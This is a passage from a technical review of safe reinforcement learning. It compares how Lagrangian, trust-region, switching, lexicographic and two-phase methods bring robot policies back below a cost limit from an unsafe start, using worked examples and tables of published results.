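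In their main experiments, they varied $K_I$ over several orders of magnitude in four Safety Gym environments, with four runs per setting. Raising $K_I$ alone eventually removed the oscillations, but return fell, apparently because $\lambda$ jumped between extremes from one iteration to the next. Adding proportional control reduced the total violation during training for all values of $K_I$ below 0.1 and kept return high. On a task where a quadruped presses buttons, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

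Later comparisons are less favourable to the PID method. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between it and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. On a car navigation task, both earned a return of 2.91, and the average cost during training was 13.7 for PID and 16.7 for TRPO-Lagrangian. However, the worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID, against 64 with TRPO-Lagrangian. In *CSPO*'s experiments, the PID method did well on speed-limit tasks but reached a return of only 6.4 on the point robot's goal task, against 21.8 for PPO-Lagrangian. The three gains probably need retuning for each type of task, which is a drawback for a method meant to make tuning easier. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more elaborate controller that estimates the disturbances acting on cost and compensates for them. The standard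 and PID updates are special cases of this controller.

### Correcting for the steepness of the constraint

*CSPO* (Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization) addresses a different problem with Lagrangian methods, which is that the same $\lambda$ can be too strong in one region of policy space and too weak in another. A strong correction overshoots the limit where a small change in the parameters changes cost a lot, and a weak one takes too long where cost barely responds. If $g = J_c - d$ is the violation, the shortest step back to the limit has length about $g / \lVert \nabla g \rVert$, so the step should be shorter where the constraint is steeper.

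The method therefore replaces $\lambda$ in the policy update with an effective multiplier

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \frac{\alpha\,\max(0, g)}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2},$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the violation that the correction aims to remove. With a violation of 35 and $\alpha = 0.3$, the target is a reduction of 10.5. A gradient of length 5 then adds 0.42 to the multiplier, and a gradient of length 2 adds 2.6. In practice the algorithm also smooths and bounds the weight $1/\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2$, because estimates of the gradient are noisy.

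The correction acts on the first update, before $\lambda$ has grown, as the proportional term in PID control does, but it is zero whenever the cost is below the limit. It therefore leaves the constrained problem's solutions unchanged, whereas a permanent extra penalty could shift them. *CSPO* also proves that a sufficiently small step reduces the violation when it is roughly above a threshold proportional to $1/\alpha$. The proof does not require $\lambda$ to be positive, so the result applies even when $\lambda$ starts at 0, as long as the gradient estimates are accurate. *CSPO* updates $\lambda$ in the standard way, so $\lambda$ still can't fall when the limit is zero.

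The experiments covered nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, each with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. One measure was the average number of 20,000-step epochs a policy needed to get back below the limit after a violation. The table covers four of the tasks. APPO is a similar method that adds a quadratic penalty without adjusting for steepness.

| Task | CSPO | APPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
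| Point robot to goal | 3.1 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| Car pressing buttons | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11.8 | 12.3 |
| Ant with speed limit | 5.2 | 4.6 | 14.0 | 8.9 |
| Half-cheetah with speed limit | 8.2 | 3.2 | 26.3 | 9.3 |

CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on all nine tasks, but APPO was faster than CSPO on three of them. Most of the improvement over PPO-Lagrangian therefore seems to come from having an immediate penalty, with a smaller contribution from the penalty's steepness on the navigation tasks. These averages pool violations from different points in training, so we can't tell from them how long the first recovery from a random policy took.

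CSPO was less sensitive than PPO-Lagrangian to the initial multiplier. Starting values between 0.001 and 0.05 led to similar results, but 0.1 made the policy too cautious and lowered its return.

### A multiplier computed afresh at each update

The method in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* does without an accumulated multiplier. RL-SGF (Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Gradient Flow) chooses the new parameters $y$ by solving a small optimisation problem around the current parameters $\theta$:

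$$\max_y\; \nabla J_r^\top (y-\theta) - \frac{\lVert y-\theta\rVert^2}{2h} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha h\,(J_c - d) + \nabla J_c^\top (y-\theta) + \frac{\lVert y-\theta\rVert^2}{2h} \le 0.$$

Here $h$ is a step size, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly the policy may approach the limit or must return to it. If the policy's cost is 10 below the limit and $\alpha h = 0.5$, the predicted cost may rise by at most 5. If its cost is 10 above the limit, the predicted cost must fall by at least 5. The squared term adds a safety margin that grows with the size of the step, since the linear prediction is less reliable for larger steps.

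The solution has the same form as a Lagrangian update,

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{h}{1+u}\big(\nabla J_r - u\,\nabla J_c\big), \qquad u = \frac{\lVert \nabla J_r + \nabla J_c \rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert \nabla J_c \rVert^2 - 2\alpha (J_c - d)}} - 1,$$

with $u$ set to zero if the reward step alone already satisfies the constraint. The weight $u$ depends only on the current policy, so it has no past violations to work off. Take two gradients of length 1 at right angles, with $\alpha = 1$. At 0.5 below the limit, $u$ is zero and the update pursues only return. On the limit $u$ is 0.41, and at 0.3 above it $u$ is 1.24. At 0.5 above, the square root reaches zero and the update becomes a pure cost-reduction step.

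Beyond that point the problem has no solution. A cold start can easily start there, because the violation is large and the cost gradient may not be.

The safety guarantee has a similar restriction. If the current policy is safe and $h$ is small enough, the exact update produces another safe policy. When the update uses estimates from enough episodes, the next policy is safe with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$ for any chosen $\delta$. The guarantee extends to policies slightly above the limit, but its condition becomes harder to meet as the violation grows, so it offers little to a robot that starts far from safe.

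*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests both situations on a flat square with five obstacles and a target, in episodes of about 50 steps. In the first task, a point that can move in any direction starts with a hand-built safe policy that steers away from obstacles, and trains for 1,500 updates. In the second, a wheeled robot starts with random parameters, which usually make it unsafe, and trains for 4,000 updates. The comparison includes CPO, the trust-region method covered in the next section, and a standard primal-dual method, which updates the policy and the multiplier in turn. The table gives averages over five seeds.

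| Method | Safe policies, safe start | Final return | Safe policies, random start | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual, initial λ = 0 | 26.68% | −53.0 | 2.17% | −60.5 |
| Primal-dual, initial λ = 4 | 85.37% | −55.5 | 83.28% | −60.7 |
| CPO | 99.88% | −41.3 | 99.72% | −61.5 |
| RL-SGF | 99.96% | −40.0 | 99.83% | −48.0 |

The share of updates with an unsafe policy gives an upper bound on how long each method took to leave the unsafe start. Over 4,000 updates, RL-SGF had an unsafe policy in about 7 on average and CPO in about 11. The primal-dual method had one in about 670 when $\lambda$ started at 4, and in more than 3,900 when $\lambda$ started at zero. RL-SGF and CPO recovered about equally fast, but only RL-SGF then learned much of the task.

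The gap between RL-SGF and the primal-dual method probably overstates the weakness of Lagrangian methods. The experiments used a step size of 0.001 for both the policy and the multiplier in the primal-dual method, while RL-SGF used $h = 0.5$ in the first task and $h = 0.1$ in the second. Some of the difference in recovery time may come from those settings rather than from the accumulated multiplier.

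The policies marked "safe" in this table can also still hit obstacles, because they only have to satisfy an estimated constraint on an average, in which steps far from obstacles can offset steps inside them. Even without discounting, satisfying the constraint in the first task guarantees only that the point avoids every obstacle with a probability of at least about 50%. With the looser settings of the second task, the same formula gives a negative lower bound, so a policy that counts as safe there could still collide in every episode.

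## Minimising cost until the constraint is met: Constrained Policy Optimization

The RL-SGF update has no solution when the violation is too large for a small step to correct. When Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) meets the same problem, it ignores return and reduces cost as fast as the trust region allows until the limit is within reach. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) designed CPO to keep every policy during training within the limit or close to it. They assumed that the first policy is feasible, so CPO's behaviour from a cold start is a by-product of its repair mechanism.

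### How one update works

CPO starts from the constrained trust-region problem given earlier, which asks for the highest reward advantage subject to a predicted cost of at most $d$. That problem is impractical to solve directly for a neural network with thousands of parameters, so CPO approximates it. From each batch it estimates four quantities:

- $g$, the gradient of return with respect to the policy's parameters;
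- $b$, the gradient of cost;
- $c = J_c(\pi_k) - d$, the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit;
- $H$, a matrix that measures how much a change in the parameters alters the policy's action probabilities (the second derivative of the KL divergence).

With $x = \theta - \theta_k$ for the change in parameters, the approximate problem is

$$\max_x\; g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^\top x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,x^\top H x \le \delta.$$

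Return and cost are now linear in the policy parameters, and the trust region is an ellipsoid around the current policy. The boundary of the cost constraint is a plane. If part of the ellipsoid lies on the safe side of that plane, the problem has a solution in the direction $H^{-1}(g - \lambda b)$. The weight $\lambda$ acts as the multiplier does in Lagrangian methods, but CPO, like RL-SGF, calculates it from scratch for each update. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ favours parameter changes that improve return or reduce cost substantially while changing the policy's behaviour only slightly.

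Achiam and colleagues use a four-legged robot, rewarded for running in a circle, to show the benefit of calculating the weight. With a fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the robot incurred very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

### The feasibility test and the recovery step

Within the trust region, the largest reduction in cost that the linear approximation predicts is

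$$\sqrt{2\delta s}, \qquad s = b^\top H^{-1} b.$$

The number $s$ is large when a small change in behaviour has a large effect on cost. If $c$ is greater than $\sqrt{2\delta s}$, the whole ellipsoid lies on the unsafe side of the plane and no nearby policy can meet the constraint. CPO then takes a recovery step:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1} b}}\; H^{-1} b.$$

$\theta_k$ are the current parameters and $\theta_{k+1}$ are the new ones. The vector $H^{-1}b$ is the direction in which cost rises fastest for a given change in behaviour, and the minus sign reverses it. The square root scales the step so that it ends on the edge of the trust region. The return gradient $g$ does not appear in the formula.

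The change from ordinary updates to recovery steps is smooth. As $c$ grows towards $\sqrt{2\delta s}$, the feasible part of the ellipsoid shrinks to the single policy that the recovery step produces. Achiam and colleagues give this as their reason for choosing the recovery direction.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" introduces the cost-minimising step as a way to recover when approximation errors cause a bad update that leaves the policy infeasible. From a cold start, this step is the normal first phase of training. The pseudocode reflects the original purpose, because after each step a line search shortens the update until the batch estimates satisfy the constraints, including the cost limit. A robot whose cost is 35 over the limit can't pass that check with any small step, so an implementation for cold starts needs a weaker check, such as requiring that predicted cost falls.

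The original experiments provide little evidence about cold starts. In them, robots ran in circles next to a forbidden area or collected apples among bombs. Under the Lagrangian method that Achiam and colleagues used for comparison, the four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about update 350, when it learned to run. Like the robots with speed limits, it became unsafe because it got better at its task. CPO's quick recovery in the random-start experiment of *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* is better evidence.

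### Seventeen updates that ignore return

Suppose the untrained robot has an average cost of 60 against a limit of 25, so that $c = 35$. Let $\delta = 0.01$, the value Achiam and colleagues used, and let $s$ stay at 200. The most that one update can take off the cost is

$$\sqrt{2 \times 0.01 \times 200} = 2.$$

A single update can therefore reach the limit only when cost is 27 or less. Sixteen recovery steps bring cost down to 28, and the seventeenth brings it to 26. The eighteenth update has to remove only 1 more, half of what it could, so it can also improve return. If the return and cost gradients are unrelated, it gains 87% as much return as an update that ignored cost ($\sqrt{1 - 0.5^2}$).

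The basic argument for reducing cost before increasing return is that, while no available policy satisfies the constraint, the choice of update affects only how long the violation lasts. Using part of an update to increase return makes it last longer.

With batches of 20,000 steps, the seventeen updates use 340,000 steps, or 3.4% of a run of ten million. The robot spends about 15,000 of those steps on hazards, which is negligible in a simulator but would be alarming in a building with people in it. A limit of zero would extend the phase to 29 updates.

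Assuming that $s$ stays constant is probably too optimistic. In the simplest case, a robot swerves with probability $p$ and otherwise drives on, and $s$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$. When $p$ rises from 50% to 95%, $s$ falls by four fifths, and the cost reduction per update falls by more than half. The last part of the descent would then take longer than the first.

Errors in the cost gradient can also end recovery too early. Achiam and colleagues found that they had to discount the cost advantages more heavily than usual for their more complex robots, because CPO otherwise substantially overestimated the size of the cost gradient and took unsafe steps. Suppose the estimate of $b$ is twice its true size. CPO then calculates $s$ as 800 and predicts that an update can remove up to 4. It leaves recovery at a cost of 28 and makes an update that is predicted to remove the remaining 3 but removes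 only 1.5. Each later update closes half of the remaining gap, so cost approaches 25 from above without reaching it.

Noise in the estimate of $c$ can also make CPO return to ordinary updates for one iteration. If contacts come in visits of 20 steps and the true average cost is 40, a batch of 20 episodes has a standard error of about 6. Roughly one batch in fifty would then give an estimate of 27 or less, which would cause such a return. Achiam and colleagues used larger batches of 50,000 or 100,000 steps, which makes this rarer.

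Constrained Policy Optimization also adds a cost in most of its tasks, equal to the estimated probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. This warns the robot before it touches anything and leaves a margin below the true limit. In a cold start, it could make the cost gradient more informative in open space, but the model that predicts danger also has to be learned from scratch.

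### What the guarantee covers

If the constrained trust-region problem has a solution, the next policy satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. With $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\delta = 0.01$, as in the experiments, the second term is about $5{,}600\,\epsilon$. A cost of 0 or 1 per step can never add up to a discounted total of more than 200, so the bound is empty once $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.036. In the earlier swerving example, where the cost advantages are −6 and +6, raising the chance of swerving from 50% to 57% already makes $\epsilon$ at least 0.84. CPO's good behaviour in practice must therefore come from its approximations being better than the worst case. During a recovery phase the bound does not apply at all, because the problem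 it refers to has no solution.

Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024) point out in *ACPO* that bounds of this kind become useless as $\gamma$ approaches 1. They also object that discounting encourages policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term. ACPO instead limits the long-run average cost per step. Its bound replaces the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ with one that depends on how quickly the influence of the robot's starting state fades. The bound still covers only the change in cost from one policy to the next, so for a robot that starts far above the limit, it can rule out a sudden deterioration but not show that the robot will ever become safe.

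### Reducing cost without giving up return

Actions that lead away from hazards often also lead away from the goal, so a step that only reduces cost can undo progress on the task. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (Xuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a recovery update that avoids this where possible. The method calculates the ratio by which each recorded action's probability should change, then trains the network to match those ratios. It doesn't need the matrix $H$ or a multiplier.

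When the policy exceeds the cost limit, the method chooses among the updates predicted to bring cost back within the limit. If some of these do not reduce return, it chooses the one with the lowest predicted cost among them. If all of them reduce return, it chooses the one that reduces return least. Both cases require at least one update in the trust region that meets the limit. When the only such update is at the very edge of the region, the method takes the same step as CPO's recovery step.

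The underlying idea of reducing cost as fast as possible without reducing return could still apply earlier in a cold start. The table below uses the running example to compare this approach with CPO's recovery step and with a step that gives return and cost equal weight. All three use the full trust region and continue until cost is at most 27. The correlation describes how closely the direction that raises return matches the direction that raises cost. Changes in return are totals over the whole phase, in units of the largest gain that one update could make.

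| Correlation | Cost only | Cost, with return held constant | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 updates, return 0 | 17 updates, return 0 | 24 updates, return +17.0 |
| 0.5 | 17 updates, return −8.5 | 20 updates, return 0 | 33 updates, return +16.5 |
| 0.9 | 17 updates, return −15.3 | 38 updates, return 0 | 74 updates, return +16.5 |

If the two directions are unrelated, ignoring return meets the limit only seven updates sooner and gives up much progress, so someone training in a simulator would have little reason to do it. At a correlation of 0.9, there is a much stronger reason to reduce cost first, because equal weights keep the robot over the limit more than four times as long. At 0.5, holding return constant is a sensible compromise, since it takes only three more updates than the cost-only rule.

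These numbers overstate how much return a cost-only phase can lose. An untrained robot earns almost none, so it cannot lose fifteen updates' worth. Both gradients also change as the policy moves. The loss is more serious for a policy that has learned the task and then drifted over its limit, which is the situation Xuan and colleagues had in mind.

Xuan and colleagues tested their method on five tasks in which a point, car or four-legged robot reached goals, pushed objects or ran in circles. Their method met the cost limit in all five, while CPO had trouble staying within it. When they removed the recovery update in one circle task, return went up, but cost rose to 15, well over the limit. This shows that the recovery update helps to enforce the limit, though it does not isolate the benefit of preserving return. They acknowledge that they have no proof of convergence.

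The method stays in recovery until cost falls below a second threshold, set lower than the limit. This margin prevents the algorithm from alternating between the two kinds of update at every batch.

CRPO, which Xu, Liang and Lan introduced in 2021, belongs to a related family that *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* calls "reward–constraint switching". The simplest version of such a rule updates only for return while cost is within the limit and only for cost while it is above. From the cold start in the example, this version behaves almost the same as CPO, making 18 cost-only updates instead of 17 and reaching a cost of 24.

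Switching and CPO differ at the cost limit. With a correlation of 0.5, each return update raises cost by 1, so cost goes from 24 to 25 to 26 before a cost update brings it back to 24. Over this cycle, the robot's average gain in return per update is half the largest possible. With CPO it is 87%, because CPO can choose updates that improve return without changing cost. The advantage of switching is that it never has to solve a problem that includes both objectives.

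### Whether cost reduction always reaches the limit

The count of seventeen updates holds only if cost can keep falling. A robot might start in a corner where moving obstacles touch it for 40 steps per episode. A large safe area lies beyond a hazardous strip, which the robot could cross in only 10 steps by driving straight. But if it drives forward just slightly more often than before, it drifts onto the strip and lingers there, so its cost rises. If every small change to the policy raises cost, the robot stays at a cost of 40 even though a feasible policy exists.

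*Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) analyses this problem in terms of infeasible stationary points, which are policies that exceed the cost limit but where the cost gradient gives no direction for improvement. Near such a point, the predicted cost reduction in CPO's recovery step, $\sqrt{2\delta s}$, shrinks towards zero. The step does not shrink with it, because the recovery formula always scales the step to the edge of the trust region. The direction is then mostly noise, and only the line search can limit the step.

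The algorithm that Yu and colleagues propose replaces return and cost with simple quadratic functions around the current policy. If no policy meets the approximate constraint, it looks for the smallest $\alpha$ for which some policy satisfies

$$\tilde J_c(\theta) \le d + \alpha,$$

where $\tilde J_c$ is the quadratic approximation of cost. Finding the smallest $\alpha$ means minimising the approximate cost without regard for return, so this step does the same job as CPO's recovery step.

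They prove that if the policies converge, they converge to a stationary point of the true constrained problem. The proof requires step sizes that shrink at suitable rates and the existence of a policy strictly within the limit. It also requires either a feasible start or the assumption that every stationary point of the cost-minimisation problem is feasible. This assumption rules out exactly the failure in question, and nobody can check it in advance for a neural network on a crowded floor.

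Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may converge to an unsafe policy if the assumption fails. They suggest starting from several different policies, because the assumption is no longer needed once training reaches a feasible policy. If 30% of random starts got stuck, five independent starts would all get stuck only 0.24% of the time. However, five starts could involve up to five times as much unsafe exploration, and Yu and colleagues do not claim to make training safe.

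Their experiment started with an infeasible policy for a linear control system with 15 state variables and 8 controls. In the run they plot, the policy became feasible after about 100 iterations, and all of their runs reached a feasible policy. The method also came within 0.02% of the best objective value after about 600 iterations on average, compared with about 5,500 for a Lagrangian method. But reducing the cost is easy in this case. Yu and colleagues cite a result that policy gradients find the global optimum for this type of system when there is no constraint. Minimising the cost alone is an unconstrained problem of this type, so the method was unlikely to get stuck at a bad stationary point.

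A policy that reaches the cost limit may still perform the task poorly, because cost-only updates are not based on return.

### A bound on recovery time from any start

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning* proves a stronger result, an upper bound on the number of updates its algorithm needs to reach low risk from any initial policy. The method replaces expected cost with a risk measure $\mathcal{R}$ between 0 and 1 that gives most weight to the earliest violations. If the task gradient and the risk gradient conflict, the method removes from each the part that opposes the other and adds the results. With exact gradients and a small enough step, this update both raises return and lowers risk. The method has no separate recovery phase, but it reduces risk alone when the two directions are almost exactly opposite.

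Starting from any policy, risk comes within $\epsilon$ of its lowest possible value after at most about

$$\frac{4}{\eta\, c_0\, c_{\text{risk}}^2\, \epsilon}$$

updates, and it stays there. Here $\eta$ is the step size, $c_0$ depends on the algorithm's settings, and $c_{\text{risk}}$ comes from an assumption about the risk gradient. Since the proof also requires $\eta$ to shrink with $\epsilon^2$, halving a small tolerance makes the bound at least eight times larger.

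The theorem does not ask for a feasible start, so formally it covers a cold start. The assumption behind $c_{\text{risk}}$ does much of the work, however. It requires that

$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{R}(\theta) \rVert \ge c_{\text{risk}}\,\big(\mathcal{R}(\theta) - \mathcal{R}^\star\big),$$

where $\mathcal{R}^\star$ is the lowest achievable risk. The gradient can then vanish only where risk is already minimal, which rules out a robot stuck in its corner. A condition of this form holds for policies that store a separate probability for every action in a finite number of states. The theorem assumes it for neural networks, and it assumes exact gradients as well.

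Low risk in this sense is also different from satisfying $J_c \le d$. When the cost only records whether a state is unsafe and the policy is deterministic, the risk measure equals the average of $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the step of the first violation. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that first touches a hazard at step 300 of every episode has a risk of only 0.05, yet it never completes a safe episode. The theorem does not include a cost limit, so it does not establish when the robot will meet one.

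The risk signal is weakest in states where a cold-started robot most needs it. Its size is proportional to $1 - s(x)$, where $s(x)$ here measures how unsafe the current state is, from 0 to 1. When $s(x) = 0.9$, the signal has a tenth of the weight it would have in a safe state. The paper notes that the signal is more informative for avoiding violations than for recovering from them.

Despite these limitations, the violation rate fell quickly in early training on the point and car goal tasks. The table gives averages over the last tenth of training, with five seeds per method.

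| Task | Violation rate, cone method | Violation rate, CPO | Return, cone method | Return, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point to goal | 4.9% | 50.2% | 23.7 | 22.4 |
| Car to goal | 0.5% | 46.9% | 28.6 | 12.7 |
| Quadruped to goal | 0.3% | 4.8% | 25.1 | 25.7 |
| Racing car to goal | 4.5% | 26.1% | 13.9 | 17.7 |

CPO may have met its own objective despite violation rates near 50%. If a violation is an episode that exceeds the cost limit, a policy whose average cost is at the limit could exceed it in about half of its episodes. CPO stops reducing cost once the average is within the limit, whereas the cone method has no limit at which to stop.

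## Learning safety first and the task second

CPO, *CSPO* and the switching methods check at every update whether cost needs correcting. A designer can instead fix the order in advance by training first for low cost and then for return while trying to keep cost low. In the running example, CPO starts improving return at a cost of 26, as soon as the limit of 25 is within reach, whereas a planned safety phase would lower cost as far as possible before training for return begins.

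Researchers call this order lexicographic, because words in a dictionary are also sorted by their first letter, and by their second only to break a tie. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) developed algorithms that maximise one reward, then a second without giving up any of the first, and so on. They proved that these algorithms converge to lexicographically optimal policies, and used them to impose safety constraints. Applied strictly, this order ranks a robot that never touches a hazard and never reaches the goal above one that always reaches the goal at an average cost of 0.1. A cost limit makes the order less strict, because every policy within the limit then counts as safe enough, and those policies are ranked by return.

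### The two phases of LexiSafe

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this softer order to offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner uses a fixed set of recorded steps and never acts in the environment. The first phase minimizes cost, and the second maximizes return among policies with $J_c \le d$. In both phases the policy must stay close to the one that collected the data, because estimates for actions missing from the data are unreliable.

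Both phases train the policy by weighted imitation. Phase one minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_c(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[e^{-\beta_c A_c(s,a)}\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big],$$

where $D$ is the dataset and $\beta_c$ sets how strongly the weights favour low-cost actions. With $\beta_c = 1$, as in the experiments, the earlier cost advantages of −6 for swerving and +6 for driving on give weights of about 403 and 0.002. If the data contain both actions equally often, the trained policy swerves almost every time. If the data contain no swerve, the policy cannot learn one.

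Phase two continues to train the same network on the same data, now with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_r(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[e^{\beta_r A_r(s,a) - \lambda A_c(s,a)}\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big].$$

(The published formula lacks the minus sign, without which minimising the loss would make good actions less likely.) The multiplier $\lambda$ follows the usual Lagrangian update. Yang, Liu and colleagues include it to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it has learned when it trains on something new.

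This term matters more than the order of the phases. Suppose the reward advantage is +9 for driving on and −9 for swerving. With $\beta_r = 1$, phase two favours swerving only if $\lambda$ exceeds 1.5, the same threshold as for the Lagrangian method. Phase one provides only the starting parameters, and enough training on the new loss can erase their influence.

The pseudocode, however, takes a cost step and then a reward step in every gradient step, although the method also allows separate phases. If both steps are the same size, their weights roughly add up, to $e^{-6} + e^{9-6\lambda}$ for driving on and $e^{6} + e^{-9+6\lambda}$ for swerving. Swerving then has the larger weight once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5. Repeating the cost step protects safety better than completing the cost phase once, but it makes the method close to joint optimisation.

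The update for $\lambda$ is also unreliable because it needs the cost of the current policy. Yang, Liu and colleagues propose to estimate this from a random batch of the dataset, but the recorded costs describe the policy that collected the data. If they average 60 against a limit of 25, $\lambda$ keeps rising however safe the new policy has become. If they average 20, $\lambda$ falls to zero, which removes the safety penalty even if the new policy exceeds the limit.

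### What LexiSafe guarantees and achieves

The main safety result bounds the cost of $\pi_{\text{safe}}$, the policy from phase one. With probability at least $1-p$,

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{safe}}) \le d + O\!\left(\frac{c_{\max}\sqrt{C}\,\sqrt{nL\log n + \log(1/p)}}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{|D|}}\right),$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of one step, $n$ and $L$ are the numbers of parameters and layers in the network, and $|D|$ is the number of recorded steps. Four times as much data halves the possible excess, but raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.995 quadruples it. The constant $C$ limits how much more often the learned policy may take an action in a given state than the data do. If the data contain no safe way past the hazards, no finite $C$ covers a policy that takes one, and the bound says nothing.

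A second bound limits how far the final policy's return falls short of the best possible return. Yang, Liu and colleagues combine the two bounds to calculate how much data a safe and nearly optimal policy requires. But neither bound limits the cost of the final policy, the one somebody would deploy.

The evidence for its safety is therefore experimental. The benchmark has twelve tasks, five with speed limits and seven in which robots run or drive in circles. Costs are expressed as fractions of the limit, so a policy is safe if its cost is below 1. The table gives averages calculated from the results for each task. BC-Safe imitates only safe trajectories, FISOR imposes hard constraints, and LSPC-O trains separate models for safety and the task.

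| Method | Safe tasks out of 12 | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 12 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| LSPC-O | 12 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| BC-Safe | 9 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| FISOR | 12 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

LexiSafe earned the highest reward, but it used far more of the permitted cost than the other two methods that were safe everywhere. That is acceptable when the cost limit is positive, but FISOR's more conservative approach would look better if the limit were zero.

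Yang, Liu and colleagues tested a version of LexiSafe with two costs, for crashes and speeding, in a driving simulator. Whichever cost was ranked first fell first, and reward rose last. A comparison method that subtracted fixed multiples of both costs from the reward failed to produce a satisfactory policy, even with a weight of 5,000 on crashes. LexiSafe also adjusts its multipliers during training, so this experiment does not isolate the benefit of ordering.

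LexiSafe removes the ordering problem of a cold start but not the danger of collecting data with a random policy. Both phases use the same recordings, so reducing cost first requires no extra time in the environment and does not reduce the data available to the second phase. But some policy had to produce those recordings. If the untrained robot, with its average cost of 60, produced them, a thousand episodes contain 60,000 steps on hazards before phase one begins. The recordings may also contain too little safe behaviour, whereas Yang, Liu and colleagues assume the data covers it sufficiently.

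### Forgetting in the second phase

Without a cost term, a second phase could quickly undo the first. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, each return update raised cost by 1, so a robot that ended phase one at zero cost would exceed a limit of 25 after 26 updates. LexiSafe's experiments do not include a run without $\lambda$, so they do not show how much forgetting $\lambda$ prevents.

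Research on continual learning, in which the task changes during training, provides indirect evidence. A common remedy for forgetting there is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty

$$\sum_i \frac{\mu}{2}\, F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

for changing parameters that mattered in an earlier task. $F_i$ measures the importance of parameter $i$, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. According to *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (2025), CPO forgot more than PPO with EWC, but PPO with EWC ignored safety in favour of reward.

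*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) tested a four-legged robot that lost and regained pairs of legs while a speed limit stayed in force. Protecting old parameters with EWC did not make the robot safe when the objective ignored cost. PPO with EWC had a total cost of about 11,100 per task, compared with 9,200 for plain PPO. Safe EWC, which also subtracts five times the cost from the reward, had a total cost of 312, compared with 886 for CPO.

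The same approach worked badly for a robot arm that had to push objects without tipping over a coffee mug. Safe EWC had the lowest total cost of any method that completed more than a few percent of its tasks, but its success rate was 14%, compared with 85% for CPO. These studies measured forgetting as lost task performance, and none of their methods began by training on cost alone. They are therefore better evidence for keeping cost in the second objective than for how fast a policy becomes unsafe without it.

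### Restricting the second phase to safe actions

Westley and Rens (2025), in *A Two-Phase Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Finding the Safe Policy Space*, avoid this kind of forgetting altogether. In their framework, ViGIS, phase one produces a list of permitted actions for each state instead of a policy. For $k$ constraints, the violation measure of an action is

$$V(s,a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max\big(0,\; P_i(s,a) - p_i\big),$$

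where $P_i$ is the probability that the action leads to a state that breaks constraint $i$, and $p_i$ is the probability the designer tolerates. An action is permitted if its measure is at most a threshold $\beta$. Phase two then runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that chooses only among permitted actions. Training on the task does not alter the list.

One variant, ViGIS-P, calculates the measure from known transition probabilities and looks one step ahead. The other, ViGIS-L, learns it by trial and error and also counts violations that may follow later. ViGIS-L has to break the constraints to learn about them, and Westley and Rens propose doing this in simulation. The table shows average violations per trial with $\beta = 0$, apparently excluding violations from phase one.

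| Environment | ViGIS-P | ViGIS-L | Comparison method | Reward under ViGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi on a grid, four constraints | 0.71 | 0.20 | 1.51 (pessimistic Q-learning) | far below ordinary Q-learning |
| Bank robber avoiding a guard | 0 | 0 | above 0 | very high by the end |
| Cart balancing a pole | not tested | 5.65 | 7.92 (deep Q-network) | slightly lower after 350 trials |

The taxi moves in its intended direction only 80% of the time. All of ViGIS-P's violations happened on two squares where even the safest move carried a 10% risk, so no action was permitted. The program then took the action with the highest expected reward. Having it take no action on those squares prevented every violation, but a real taxi would then need someone to move it. ViGIS-L probably did better because its longer view kept the taxi away from those squares.

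In the cart-pole task, a neural network replaced the table of violation measures, so the reliability of the learned list depended on the network. The cart still left its permitted range 5.65 times per trial, even though the threshold was zero.

Methods that carry over a learned safety component have the same weakness. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) first trains a critic to estimate the probability of future failure, then uses it to constrain the policy on a new task. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) trains a separate safety policy that takes over when exploration becomes dangerous. The agent made no mistakes in three runs with one such policy and more than 25 with the worst. In the cart-pole task, every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over, which suggests that it had trained too little on the states where it was needed.

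### Less exploration after the safety phase

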